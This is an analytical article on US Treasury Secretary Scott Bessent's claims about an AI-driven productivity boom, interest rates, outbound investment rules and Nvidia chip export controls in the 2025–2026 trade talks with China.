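# Scott Bessent on AI, productivity and technology competition with China

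## Bessent, the Treasury and who decides on AI chips

Scott Bessent, a former hedge-fund manager, has been the United States Secretary of the Treasury since January 28, 2025. In 2025 he argued that artificial intelligence would bring a boom in productivity (output per hour worked) like that of the 1990s, and that the United States must not lose the AI race to China. He also leads US economic talks with China, where limits on AI chip sales became part of the bargaining, so he is closer to AI policy than most finance ministers. But other people make several of the most important decisions, including who may buy the chips.

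Bessent was born in South Carolina in 1962 and studied political science at Yale. In 1991 he joined Soros Fund Management, George Soros's investment firm, where he was a leading member of the team that made about $1 billion in September 1992 by betting against the British pound. He taught economic history at Yale from 2006 to 2011, then returned to the firm as chief investment officer until 2015 and made it another $1.2 billion by betting against the Japanese yen. The assets of his own fund, Key Square Group, shrank from $5.1 billion in 2017 to $577 million in 2023.

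Bessent draws on his teaching as much as his trading. On October 15, 2025, CNBC's Sara Eisen asked him whether AI spending had become a bubble. "I'm not an economist, I'm an economic historian," he replied, according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). He said he had taught the history of booms and busts, and agreed when Eisen added that he had traded them too. He also makes his case for AI mostly by comparing it with earlier booms, above all that of the 1990s.

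### What the Treasury controls

Bessent's counterpart in the talks with Beijing is He Lifeng, China's vice premier for economic affairs. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, negotiates alongside Bessent. Bessent told Eisen that Greer's team handled both the big picture and all the details, which suggests that the Treasury could not run these negotiations alone.

Bessent has firmer authority over investment. He chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and real estate for national security risks. The Treasury also runs a newer program that restricts what Americans may invest in abroad. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) puts the CFIUS budget at roughly $45 million in fiscal year 2025, while the act authorizes $150 million for the Treasury's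 newer program in each of the following two years.

The outbound investment program began with an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in August 2023, and its rules took effect on January 2, 2025. It is based on the idea that American investors bring contacts, management help and credibility as well as money, all of which can help a Chinese company whose technology has military uses. In the program's first 21 months, the Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The count leaves out deals that investors dropped because of the rules, so it is a poor measure of how much money the program has kept out of China.

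In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law and widened it, and on October 22, 2026 Bessent's department proposed new rules to match. The main changes, drawn from WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) and Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), are these:

| | Rules in force since January 2025 | Rules proposed in October 2026 |
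|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| AI | Ban for certain uses or above set amounts of training computation; notification for some other deals | Ban on investing in a covered company that develops any AI system |
| Chips | Ban for some activities, notification for others | Longer list of bans, including high-bandwidth memory; notification for work on any other chip |
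| Biotechnology | Not covered | Ban across a broad range of activities |
| Firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | No separate rule | Ban on deals that would otherwise need only notification |

The AI row is the largest change. Under the present rules, an investor must check how much computation went into a model and what the model is for. The proposal drops both tests. Rhodium Group notes that its definition of an AI system is also broad enough to cover agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. (The text says "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's term for AI.) A second change would base the rules on where a company does its main business, whatever its formal headquarters. This would close a gap exposed when the American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that had moved its legal home to Singapore,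 and the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal.

Some of this breadth was Bessent's choice. Congress listed five sectors, and the law allows the secretary to add others, according to the Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Bessent added biotechnology. But the proposal has large exemptions. According to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases. The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. The public had until December 7 to comment, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. Until then, the 2025 rules apply.

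The Treasury also administers financial sanctions. In July 2026, Bessent threatened to use them against Chinese AI model developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

Bessent has much less influence over interest rates, which the Federal Reserve, the central bank, sets independently of the Treasury. In 2025 he led the search for the Fed's next chair, hoping to find someone like Alan Greenspan, who was chair during the 1990s boom. By mid-October he had cut eleven candidates to five, and he planned to give President Donald Trump three or four names to choose from.

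### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using one means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An ordinary computer processor is flexible but does only a few calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands at once. Developers link many AI chips together to train models and to run them. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers using huge amounts of data, which takes enormous computing power. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Inference needs less computing power per task but depends heavily on memory, because the chip must keep fetching the model's numbers.

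The American company Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely on them. Since October 7, 2022, the United States has restricted their sale to China through export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the original policy as "freeze-in-place". Washington limited how powerful a chip China could buy and tightened the limit over time, so that the American lead in AI would grow as chips improved. The Trump administration has objected that, under a fixed limit, American companies would lose the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, as soon as Huawei could make chips as powerful as the limit allows.

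Three Nvidia products come up repeatedly in the arguments about China. The weakest is the H20, which Nvidia introduced in late 2023 to stay within the American limits. Nvidia cut its computing power sharply but gave it strong memory, so it is poor for training large models but good for running models. The H20 would therefore help China only a little in building the most advanced model, but Rhodium Group argues that it supplies much of what China lacks to put AI to work across its factories and logistics. How much of a risk the chip poses depends on which of these outcomes one fears.

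The H200 is much stronger and can do both jobs. It is a later version of the H100, with more and faster memory. Blackwell, Nvidia's leading generation in 2025, is one generation newer than the H200.

### Who licenses the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences for these chips and does not need Bessent's approval. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive sensitive American technology.

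Bessent drew attention to this division himself on CNBC on November 13, 2026, when he discussed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys advanced Nvidia chips and sells computing power. Chinese firms use that computing power remotely, so no chip has to enter China. Bessent said the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months". *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, in which he added, "But Commerce has the pen." Megaspeed maintains that it takes American export law extremely seriously, and it had earlier said there was "no evidence" that it shipped chips illegally into China. If Bessent's account is right, Commerce could hold up a listing that four other agencies wanted, at least as long as the president did not step in.

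In the same interview he said that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick’s U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026). Whatever Trump told his cabinet, the written policy allowed some of those chips. A rule published in January 2026 let Commerce consider sales of the H200, which is above the H100, case by case. By May 11 Commerce had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee figure in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That total covers the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, and is about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the companies had requested. An approval is not a completed sale, and Nvidia says that it shipped limited volumes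 and has since stopped.

Two days after the interview, Commerce announced a rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. It is odd for an agency to announce that somebody else wrote its rule. Lutnick's department may have been giving credit, or it may have been distancing itself from the rule. The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its two main requirements. The chips now need a licence if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, and so do most sales of advanced chips to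 Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

So Bessent can write chip policy when the White House backs him, but Commerce has to issue it and still decides individual licences. On November 20, Bessent said, "The proper chip restrictions are in place." Lutnick kept his post, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced in early December that he would testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

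### Rare earths and the case for industrial policy

China has its own licensing system, which covers rare earths, a group of metals that American factories need for magnets, cars, weapons and electronics. The ores are fairly common, but separating and refining them is difficult. Bessent told Eisen that China had about 70% of the mining but 95% of the processing. He introduced the figures with "I think" and gave no source, so they are best read as a rough estimate. The gap between them matters more than the exact values, because a new mine in California or Australia does not end dependence on China if the ore still has to go there for refining.

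Better evidence of China's leverage comes from April 2025, when it put seven rare earths under export control during the tariff fight with Washington. It then restricted licences for the materials and the magnets, which threatened production lines around the world, Rhodium Group report. A magnet shortage can stop a car plant fairly soon, while a chip shortage slows an AI developer down. Asked whether this gave China a hold over the United States, Bessent answered that "we have lots of leverage on them too" and named semiconductors and aircraft engines. Each government can withhold something the other cannot quickly replace, which is how chip licences became something to bargain over in trade negotiations.

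Bessent's longer-term answer is industrial policy, in which the government deliberately supports chosen industries. This is a change from May 2025, when he presented the administration's program to investors as trade policy, tax cuts and deregulation, with more semiconductors as one of the hoped-for results (*Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Remarks before the Milken Institute Global Conference*). By October, days after China announced new limits on rare earths, he was saying that a country facing "a non-market economy like China" has to use industrial policy.

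Bessent argued that for twenty years, whenever a company in a market economy opened a rare earth refinery, China cut its prices until the company failed, so private investors learned to stay away. In his view, no single investor can solve this, since the low price lasts only until the competitor is gone, but a government can by guaranteeing a minimum price and promising to buy in advance. He said that Washington would do both "across a range of industries". He also wanted a strategic reserve of minerals, like the existing one for oil, and expected the government to take stakes in more private companies, in addition to the five or so that Eisen had counted by then.

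He illustrated the past neglect with a story about CFIUS, the committee he now chairs. He said that China's leading rare earth company once belonged to General Motors and that Chinese buyers acquired it in 1995. By his account, CFIUS required them to keep it in the United States for five years, and it left after five years and a day.

Eisen objected that government stakes in private companies sound socialist and that picking winners is not how America does things. Bessent answered that this attitude had caused the rare earth problem. But he accepted that the policy should cover only strategic industries, and that the government should check whether it had met its goal and then move on. He had identified seven such industries in a paper for a 2024 speech, and in the interview he named five: pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, shipbuilding, steel and rare earths. He did not say how anyone would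 know that the goal had been met, and industries that receive a guaranteed price rarely say when they no longer need it.

The argument also fits some of the five better than others. It was designed for rare earths, where a dominant seller undercuts newcomers. In advanced chips, American companies already lead in design. The weak point is manufacturing, much of which is done in Taiwan, and a price floor doesn't address that. For chips, Bessent made a more general point about supply, that the pandemic had been a "test run" for losing access to essential goods, and cited the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. He said the stake was converted from a grant the company was already getting. It gives taxpayers a share in any gains but no say in how Intel is run.

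## The argument that AI will raise growth without inflation

Bessent argues that tax breaks and deregulation lead companies to invest more, above all in AI. As companies use AI, he reasons, each hour of work yields more, so the economy can grow faster without prices rising faster. The Federal Reserve can then keep interest rates lower than it otherwise would. By December 2026, companies had increased their investment and productivity was growing at a respectable rate, but inflation was close to 4% and the Fed had begun raising rates.

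### From tax breaks to productivity

Bessent (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument's early steps in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, a speech to the Economic Club of Minnesota on January 8. The tax law of July 4, 2025 allows "full expensing", which lets a company that builds a factory or buys equipment deduct the whole cost from its taxable income at once instead of over several years. The total deduction is the same, but a tax saving now is worth more than one later, which makes some borderline projects worthwhile. Bessent credited the law with a 12% surge in capital expenditure, or capex (business spending on lasting assets such as factories, data centers and chips), over the first three quarters of 2025. Two of those quarters ended before the law passed. Companies may have been counting on it, but the tax break can hardly explain the whole surge, and AI is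 the obvious other possible cause.

Deregulation is supposed to help finance the investment. In his October 2025 interview with Sara Eisen, Bessent cited a newspaper estimate that looser bank rules may have allowed banks to lend another $2.5 trillion, much of which could go into capital spending.

He has been fairly precise about when the benefits would come. Bayly reported in *Bessent* that in July 2025 he said the country was "on the cusp" of productivity growth like that of the 1990s. Technology executives at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, had told him that AI could start to make a difference in the first or second quarter of 2026. On October 15 he gave Eisen the same dates, which he attributed to Silicon Valley investors and corporate America. These people know the technology well, but many of them profit when others believe in it.

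Higher productivity can hold prices down by slowing the rise in unit labor cost, the labor cost of each unit of output. Suppose wages rise 4% in a year. If productivity grows 1.5%, an hour of work costs 4% more and yields 1.5% more, so unit labor cost rises about 2.5%. If productivity grows 3%, the same pay rise adds only about 1%. Companies can then pay more without charging much more or giving up profit, which is what Bessent means by non-inflationary growth. This reasoning is sound for labor costs, but it doesn't cover other costs, such as oil.

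When Eisen asked about a bubble, Bessent suggested that the boom could be in its "third inning" of nine, in both usage and investment. He later compared the moment with the railroads of the late 1800s and the internet in the 1990s. These are odd examples to offer as reassurance, because although both technologies transformed the economy, both booms included crashes that ruined many investors. AI could likewise make the country more productive and still lose its current investors a great deal of money.

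### How far rates should fall

Asked in July 2025 how to prepare for the boom, Bessent attached a condition to his advice on interest rates: "If the inflation numbers are low, then we should be cutting rates." On August 13 he went further. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urges Fed to Lower Rates by 150 Basis Points or More* (2025) quotes him saying that on any model "we should probably be 150, 175 basis points lower," or 1.5 to 1.75 percentage points. The Fed's target range was then 4.25% to 4.5%, so this meant a rate of 3% or less. He suggested starting with a half-point cut in September.

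The next day, in Fox Business' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushes back on claims he's pressuring the Fed*, Bessent said he had not told the Fed what to do. He said he had only described a model in which the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, was about 150 basis points below the actual rate. He had mentioned models the day before, but he had also said on television that rates "should" be much lower, and people would probably take that as advice to the Fed when it comes from a Treasury secretary.

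By November 25, Bessent had linked productivity to interest rates. He said in a CNBC interview, transcribed in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bessent Predicts '1990s Scenario'*, that he was already seeing the same kind of productivity as in Greenspan's time, so the country could have lower interest rates along with higher growth. The Fed had cut rates twice by then and cut them again in December.

### What Greenspan did, and when

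Bessent relies heavily on one episode from the mid-1990s, which Wiseman (2026) recounts in *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*. American wages were rising but inflation wasn't. Higher productivity would have explained this, but the official statistics showed no increase. Some policymakers at the Fed expected rising wages to push up prices and wanted to raise interest rates.

Alan Greenspan, then Fed chair, thought the productivity statistics were wrong. Companies buying computers kept telling the Fed how much more efficient they had become. He had his staff go through decades of data, which showed service firms, from retailers to law practices, becoming less productive despite stiff competition and heavy spending on technology. Greenspan didn't believe it, and in September 1996 he persuaded his colleagues to leave interest rates unchanged. The economy then grew more than 4% a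 year from 1997 through 2000, unemployment fell to 3.8%, and inflation stayed below 2% for 17 months in a row. The missing productivity gains eventually appeared in the official figures.

Bessent concludes that a Fed chair needs an "open mind", the quality he said he wanted when he led the search for a new one. Several economists accept the story but disagree with the lesson he draws from it. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, pointed out that Greenspan's insight was a reason to hold off on raising rates, at a time when nobody was asking whether to cut them. Bessent's Minnesota speech fits Goolsbee's version rather well, since he praised Greenspan in it for having "resisted premature rate hikes".

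Bessent's August argument offers a reply. If the rate is already well above neutral, the Fed is slowing the economy even when it holds the rate steady, and a cut would only slow the economy less. That reply depends on where neutral is, and Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argued that AI is likely to push rates up. Companies borrow to build data centers, and households that expect higher pay save less and borrow more. Both increase the demand for loans relative to savings, which raises the neutral rate, the interest rate at which the economy is in balance. Barr concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". If he is right, the boom Bessent describes weakens his own case for cuts, and a bigger boom would weaken it further.

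Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard objected that Bessent leaves out part of the history. From mid-1999 Greenspan's Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5% in less than a year, while the productivity boom was still going. Perkins also noted that trade barriers were falling in the 1990s and are now rising. The federal government was running budget surpluses by the end of that decade and now borrows heavily. Bessent's answer on tariffs, which he gave Eisen in October 2025, is that a tariff raises prices once and a one-time adjustment is not inflation. That argument is reasonable for a single tariff but weaker when tariffs keep changing.

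Another difference seems to me the most damaging. Greenspan looked for hidden productivity because inflation was lower than it should have been, and he took that as his evidence. When Bessent made his case, inflation was already above the Fed's 2% target, so there was no such puzzle to explain.

Other economists doubted that AI had much to do with the good productivity figures of mid-2025. Joe Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM attributed them to automation that companies had bought when they could not find enough workers during and after the pandemic. Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution said that companies change slowly because managers have to understand a new technology and then train people to use it. Bessent's own timeline supports these doubts, since he expected AI to start raising productivity only in 2026.

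### When the spending is itself the growth

In the November interview, CNBC's Becky Quick asked Bessent whether the whole economy would sink if business investment in AI slowed. The Wall Street Journal had reported that this investment might account for as much as half of economic growth in the first six months of 2025.

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts a data center as investment while companies build and equip it, and the full amount counts even if the center then stands idle. Any productivity gains from AI come later, such as when an insurer handles more claims with the same staff or a programmer finishes in one day work that used to take three. An AI building boom can therefore raise GDP for years before anyone knows whether AI has made the country more productive.

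Growth from AI investment is also easy to lose. If companies spend the same large amount on AI two years running, that spending adds a lot to the level of GDP in the second year but nothing to its growth. If they spend less, it reduces growth.

Imports make AI investment's contribution to GDP smaller than it looks. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP", because GDP measures only what a country produces. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers, $70 million of which goes to factories abroad. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $70 million, and GDP rises by $30 million. This matters a good deal for AI because factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced chips. Any estimate that counts the investment but not the imports will exaggerate how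 much American growth depends on AI. The imported chips can still raise productivity once in use.

Bessent did not dispute the Journal's figure. He answered that capital spending would spread to other industries in 2026, citing Boeing, which was expanding its plant in his home town of Charleston, South Carolina. Then he turned to the race with China, which he called "pass-fail". His capital spending forecast has held up fairly well. In October 2026 the new Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, said high-tech investment was leading the acceleration but other categories had broadened too.

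### Growth and productivity in 2026

Bessent's figures for growth have been too high. In Minnesota he said the economy had grown at nearly 3% in the fourth quarter of 2025, before any official estimate existed. The figure now stands at 0.2% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That quarter included a long government shutdown, but he had already taken it into account.

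Semafor's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him in April saying that in February he would have predicted growth of over 4% for the year. War with Iran had since pushed up energy prices, and he now expected "a big catch-up" later. Growth did pick up, from an annual rate of about 2.4% in the first half to 4.3% in the third quarter. Brown reports that the AI buildout and software were among the reasons the government revised the third-quarter figure up from 3.4%. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, gives a late-November estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter. Those rates average about 3% for the year, which is short of Bessent's 4% but well above the 1.7% or 1.8% that he mocked the Congressional Budget Office for assuming.

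Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% while unit labor costs fell at a rate of 0.7%, as Bessent's argument predicts. But quarterly productivity figures are volatile, and the first estimate for the previous quarter was only 1.4%. The change over a full year is a better guide, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives that figure. In the earlier illustration, with wages up 4%, productivity growth of 2.1% would leave unit labor costs rising about 1.9%. That is helpful, but it falls short of a boom that would change what the Fed can do. The third-quarter figure may be revised up, because the bureau published it before the government raised its estimate of GDP.

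None of these statistics isolates AI's effect on output per hour. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, so the gains came mostly from other industries. That is consistent with AI doing office work, but also with several other explanations.

### Inflation and the Fed

The forecast has failed most plainly on inflation. In January 2026 Bessent said the stage was set for "robust, non-inflationary growth". Brown reports that consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October on the Fed's preferred measure, and 3.3% without food and energy.

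The war explains part of this. Bessent could not have been expected to forecast it in January, but he did forecast what would follow it. In April he said that if ever there was a "Team Transitory", this was it, using the nickname for those who wrongly expected the inflation of 2021 to fade quickly. He added that inflation without food and energy was coming down. In June he told the Senate Finance Committee that inflation would be a "short-term blip", according to *Scott Bessent says America's in a 'manufacturing renaissance'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The blip had not ended by October. The best evidence for his view is that prices rose at an annual rate of just 2.1% over the third quarter, but they then rose 0.3% in October alone, a much faster pace.

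Bessent changed his advice on interest rates. When asked in April whether the Fed should cut rates, he answered "Eventually" and said it should "wait and see" for now.

Warsh, who was chosen through Bessent's search and became Fed chair in May, had argued before his appointment that AI could justify lower rates. The Fed waited at first, but on September 16 he and his colleagues voted unanimously to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, the first increase since 2023. *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (Irwin, 2026) attributes the increase to inflation that had been above target for nearly six years and had picked up again with energy prices.

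The Fed held rates at its next meeting, on October 28, although two members wanted another increase, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) said that productivity growth was strong and that capital spending was historically high as a share of GDP, so he agreed with Bessent about much of the boom. But he also said that inflation was too high and that the Fed had to bring it down, a position that looks closer to Greenspan's in 1999 than to Greenspan's in 1996.

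In early December most forecasters expected another quarter-point increase on December 9. Even without that increase, the rate had fallen only half a point since Bessent said it should be at least a point and a half lower. His July 2025 condition for a cut, that inflation be low, would not support one now either.

### Jobs

Bessent told Eisen that an employment boom always follows a boom in capital spending. He expected "some shuffling in the labor force" and was not worried about mass unemployment "at all". He advised young people to learn to use AI, and recalled that in his first job, in 1984, he was put in charge of a project because he knew how to use the office software.

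Bessent's promise of an employment boom is in some tension with the rest of his argument. In July 2025, by Bayly's account, he thought the boom would not be inflationary partly because AI might need fewer people. In Minnesota he disagreed with economists who worried that GDP could grow without jobs. He said the difference between growth in output and growth in labor is productivity, and that companies might keep the gains as profit at first but higher real wages would follow. His definition is correct, but it means that for any given rate of growth, the faster productivity rises, the fewer extra hours of work the economy needs, so jobs multiply only if output grows faster than productivity.

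So far there has been neither an employment boom nor mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4%, the lowest since January 2025, as Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports. The lower rate is less encouraging than it appears, because MarketPulse's *US payrolls fall by 6,000 in November* notes that the share of people working or looking for work slipped, and people who stop looking no longer count as unemployed. One month of data is weak evidence of a trend, and in October Warsh said that hiring was noticeably ahead of the previous year.

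Bessent's case is harder to make for factories. In June he told senators that the country was having a "manufacturing renaissance" and pointed to about 90,000 construction jobs tied to new plants. Lichtenberg found that employment in manufacturing itself was only slightly above its pre-pandemic level and had fallen again in some months of 2026. Goldman Sachs economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei had argued in 2025 that "jobless growth" was probably the new normal, driven more by productivity, AI and capital spending than by broad hiring.

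## AI chips in the trade talks with China

Bessent has said that in 2025 the United States used export limits on the H20, an Nvidia AI chip weakened for the Chinese market, as a bargaining tool with China. A month before saying this, he had told the Senate that the government was not trading chips for rare earths. The United States later also approved sales of the stronger H200, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. By December 2026, China had refused most of the chips on offer and Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

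### From Geneva to Busan

In April 2025, the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% and China raised its own to 125%. Bessent and He Lifeng then led five rounds of talks. After those, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea.

| Talks in 2025 | United States | China | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 10–11 | Wanted rare earths to flow again; cut its new tariffs to 30% for 90 days | Wanted tariff relief; cut its tariffs to 10% and promised to suspend other countermeasures taken since April 2 | Absent from the joint statement, though Bessent later said the H20 was in play |
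| London, June 9–10 | Wanted magnets; agreed to lift some recent export restrictions | Wanted looser export controls; agreed to approve rare earth exports | Bessent denied a trade in June and described one in July |
| Stockholm, July 28–29 | Wanted China to open its markets and stop buying Iranian oil; later extended the truce to November 10 | Wanted the truce extended; kept its own tariff cuts in place | Washington had reversed the H20 ban two weeks earlier |
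| Madrid, September 14–15 | Wanted the video app TikTok out of Chinese control | Wanted fewer limits on trade and investment; accepted a framework for TikTok | No announced concession; a Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law during the talks |
| Kuala Lumpur, October 25–26 | Wanted China's new rare earth rules withdrawn; dropped a threatened 100% tariff | Wanted relief from tariffs and new export controls; agreed to delay its rules | No announced concession |
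| Busan, October 30 | Cut its fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10%; suspended a new export control for a year | Suspended its October rules for a year; promised to buy soybeans | Trump said that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell |

The Geneva truce nearly collapsed within weeks. On May 13, a day after the two governments announced it, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export law. China protested and was also slow to issue rare earth licences. The United States considered the delay a breach of the deal and responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet engine parts. In London, each side agreed to undo some of its restrictions. The London deal therefore covered export controls, and the dispute is only about whether it also covered AI chips.

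A worse crisis began on September 29, when Commerce extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. On October 9 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. Beijing would also decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for making the most advanced chips, which put the Asian factories that supply Nvidia at risk. Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff from November 1.

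In Busan each government suspended its new rule for a year. China kept its April controls on seven rare earths but promised broader licences for American users. It thus obtained a tariff cut and relief from the ownership rule largely by postponing a three-week-old measure. Beijing probably learned from this that threatening rare earth supplies works.

### The H20 ban and the 15% deal

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government said the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the requirement was to last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, an accounting loss on chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. The actual charge was lower, about $4.5 billion,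 because the company found other uses for some of the materials.

On July 14, three months after being told that the licence requirement would apply for the "indefinite future", Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before.

In August the government added a condition that Nvidia and AMD hand over 15% of what they earned from selling certain chips to China. Export Compliance Daily describes this as 15% of profits, but Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025) describes it as 15% of revenue. On $1 billion of sales, 15% of revenue would be $150 million, while 15% of profit would be $75 million if half of those sales were profit.

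Bessent said the idea was Trump's and that the money could help pay down the national debt. The debt was then about $37 trillion, so $150 million would have covered roughly 0.0004% of it. Bessent also called the arrangement a "beta test" that could spread to other industries, which was a better financial argument for it.

The deal had two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The companies' agreement to pay would be a weak defence for the administration, because refusing meant losing the licence. The companies themselves were unlikely to sue the agency that decides their applications.

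There was very little revenue to share. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and Beijing then urged Chinese firms not to buy it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025. At 15%, the US government's share would be about $7.5 million.

### "No quid pro quo" and the "negotiating chip"

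On June 11, 2025, the day after the London talks ended, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Bessent about a report that Washington might loosen chip controls to get rare earths. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," Bessent replied, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals*. Asked whether China would get more access to advanced chips, he said the administration had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20, which he called "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip".

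On July 15 Bloomberg TV asked him why the administration had changed its mind about the H20. He called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". When the interviewer asked whether this made it a quid pro quo after all, he said it was "all part of a mosaic", in which each side had things the other wanted. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said more directly that week that the chip sales were part of the deal over magnets. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also described them as part of the overall trade negotiation.

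The H20 restriction may have been a bargaining tool from the beginning. The official reason in April is weak evidence against this, since export controls need a national security justification whatever the motive. But Nvidia had to prepare for a permanent loss, and nothing public from April suggests that the government planned to lift the restriction in exchange for Chinese concessions.

Bessent may instead have given the ban this purpose only in hindsight. The administration had an obvious interest in doing so, because a concession that secured magnets looks better than a favor to Nvidia after a meeting with its chief executive. But a senior official had said on June 9, before anyone needed to explain a reversal, that Washington was willing to lift controls on certain chips in exchange for rare earths. That makes it hard to believe that the whole account was invented in July.

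A senator who heard Bessent's June answer would have concluded that AI chips were not part of the bargaining, but by his later account they were. In July he said the H20 restriction had been used as leverage in several places, including London, where talks had ended only the day before his June testimony. The most charitable interpretation is that in June he meant only that no exchange had been completed, since the restriction was still in force and no H20 licences had been promised publicly.

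The administration most likely imposed the control for security reasons, or at least defended it on those grounds, and had begun to bargain with it by June. The June denial was misleading, even if its exact wording can be defended.

Bessent gave a second explanation on July 15. He said that the H20 could be sold if Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, and suggested that they did. This fits badly with the first explanation, because if China already had an equivalent, permission to buy the H20 was worth little to it and Beijing probably would not have given up much in return.

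### The case for selling, and the replies

The first of Bessent's two claims in favor of selling is that the H20 is harmless. In August 2025 he said that there were "no national security concerns" because the chip was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". Two months earlier he had called it "very upper-end". Nvidia had not released several new generations of chips in between, so his description changed because the policy he was defending had changed.

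Bessent's second claim is that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Chinese customers will buy from Huawei, which can use the income to improve its chips and then sell them around the world. He said he did not want "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building ports, railways and power plants in other countries. His argument has a real basis, because developers write software to suit a particular company's chips, and moving it to another company's chips takes time and money. A country full of programmers who use Nvidia would therefore be slower to switch.

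Critics in both parties disputed the first claim. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, called the decision "misguided" and inconsistent with the administration's earlier position. Bessent's ranking also leaves out the H20's strong memory, which is why Rhodium Group was concerned about the chip.

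Senator Elizabeth Warren added that American start-ups and universities were waiting months or years for AI chips. Her objection is strongest when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because making chips for China may then use factory capacity that could have supplied American buyers.

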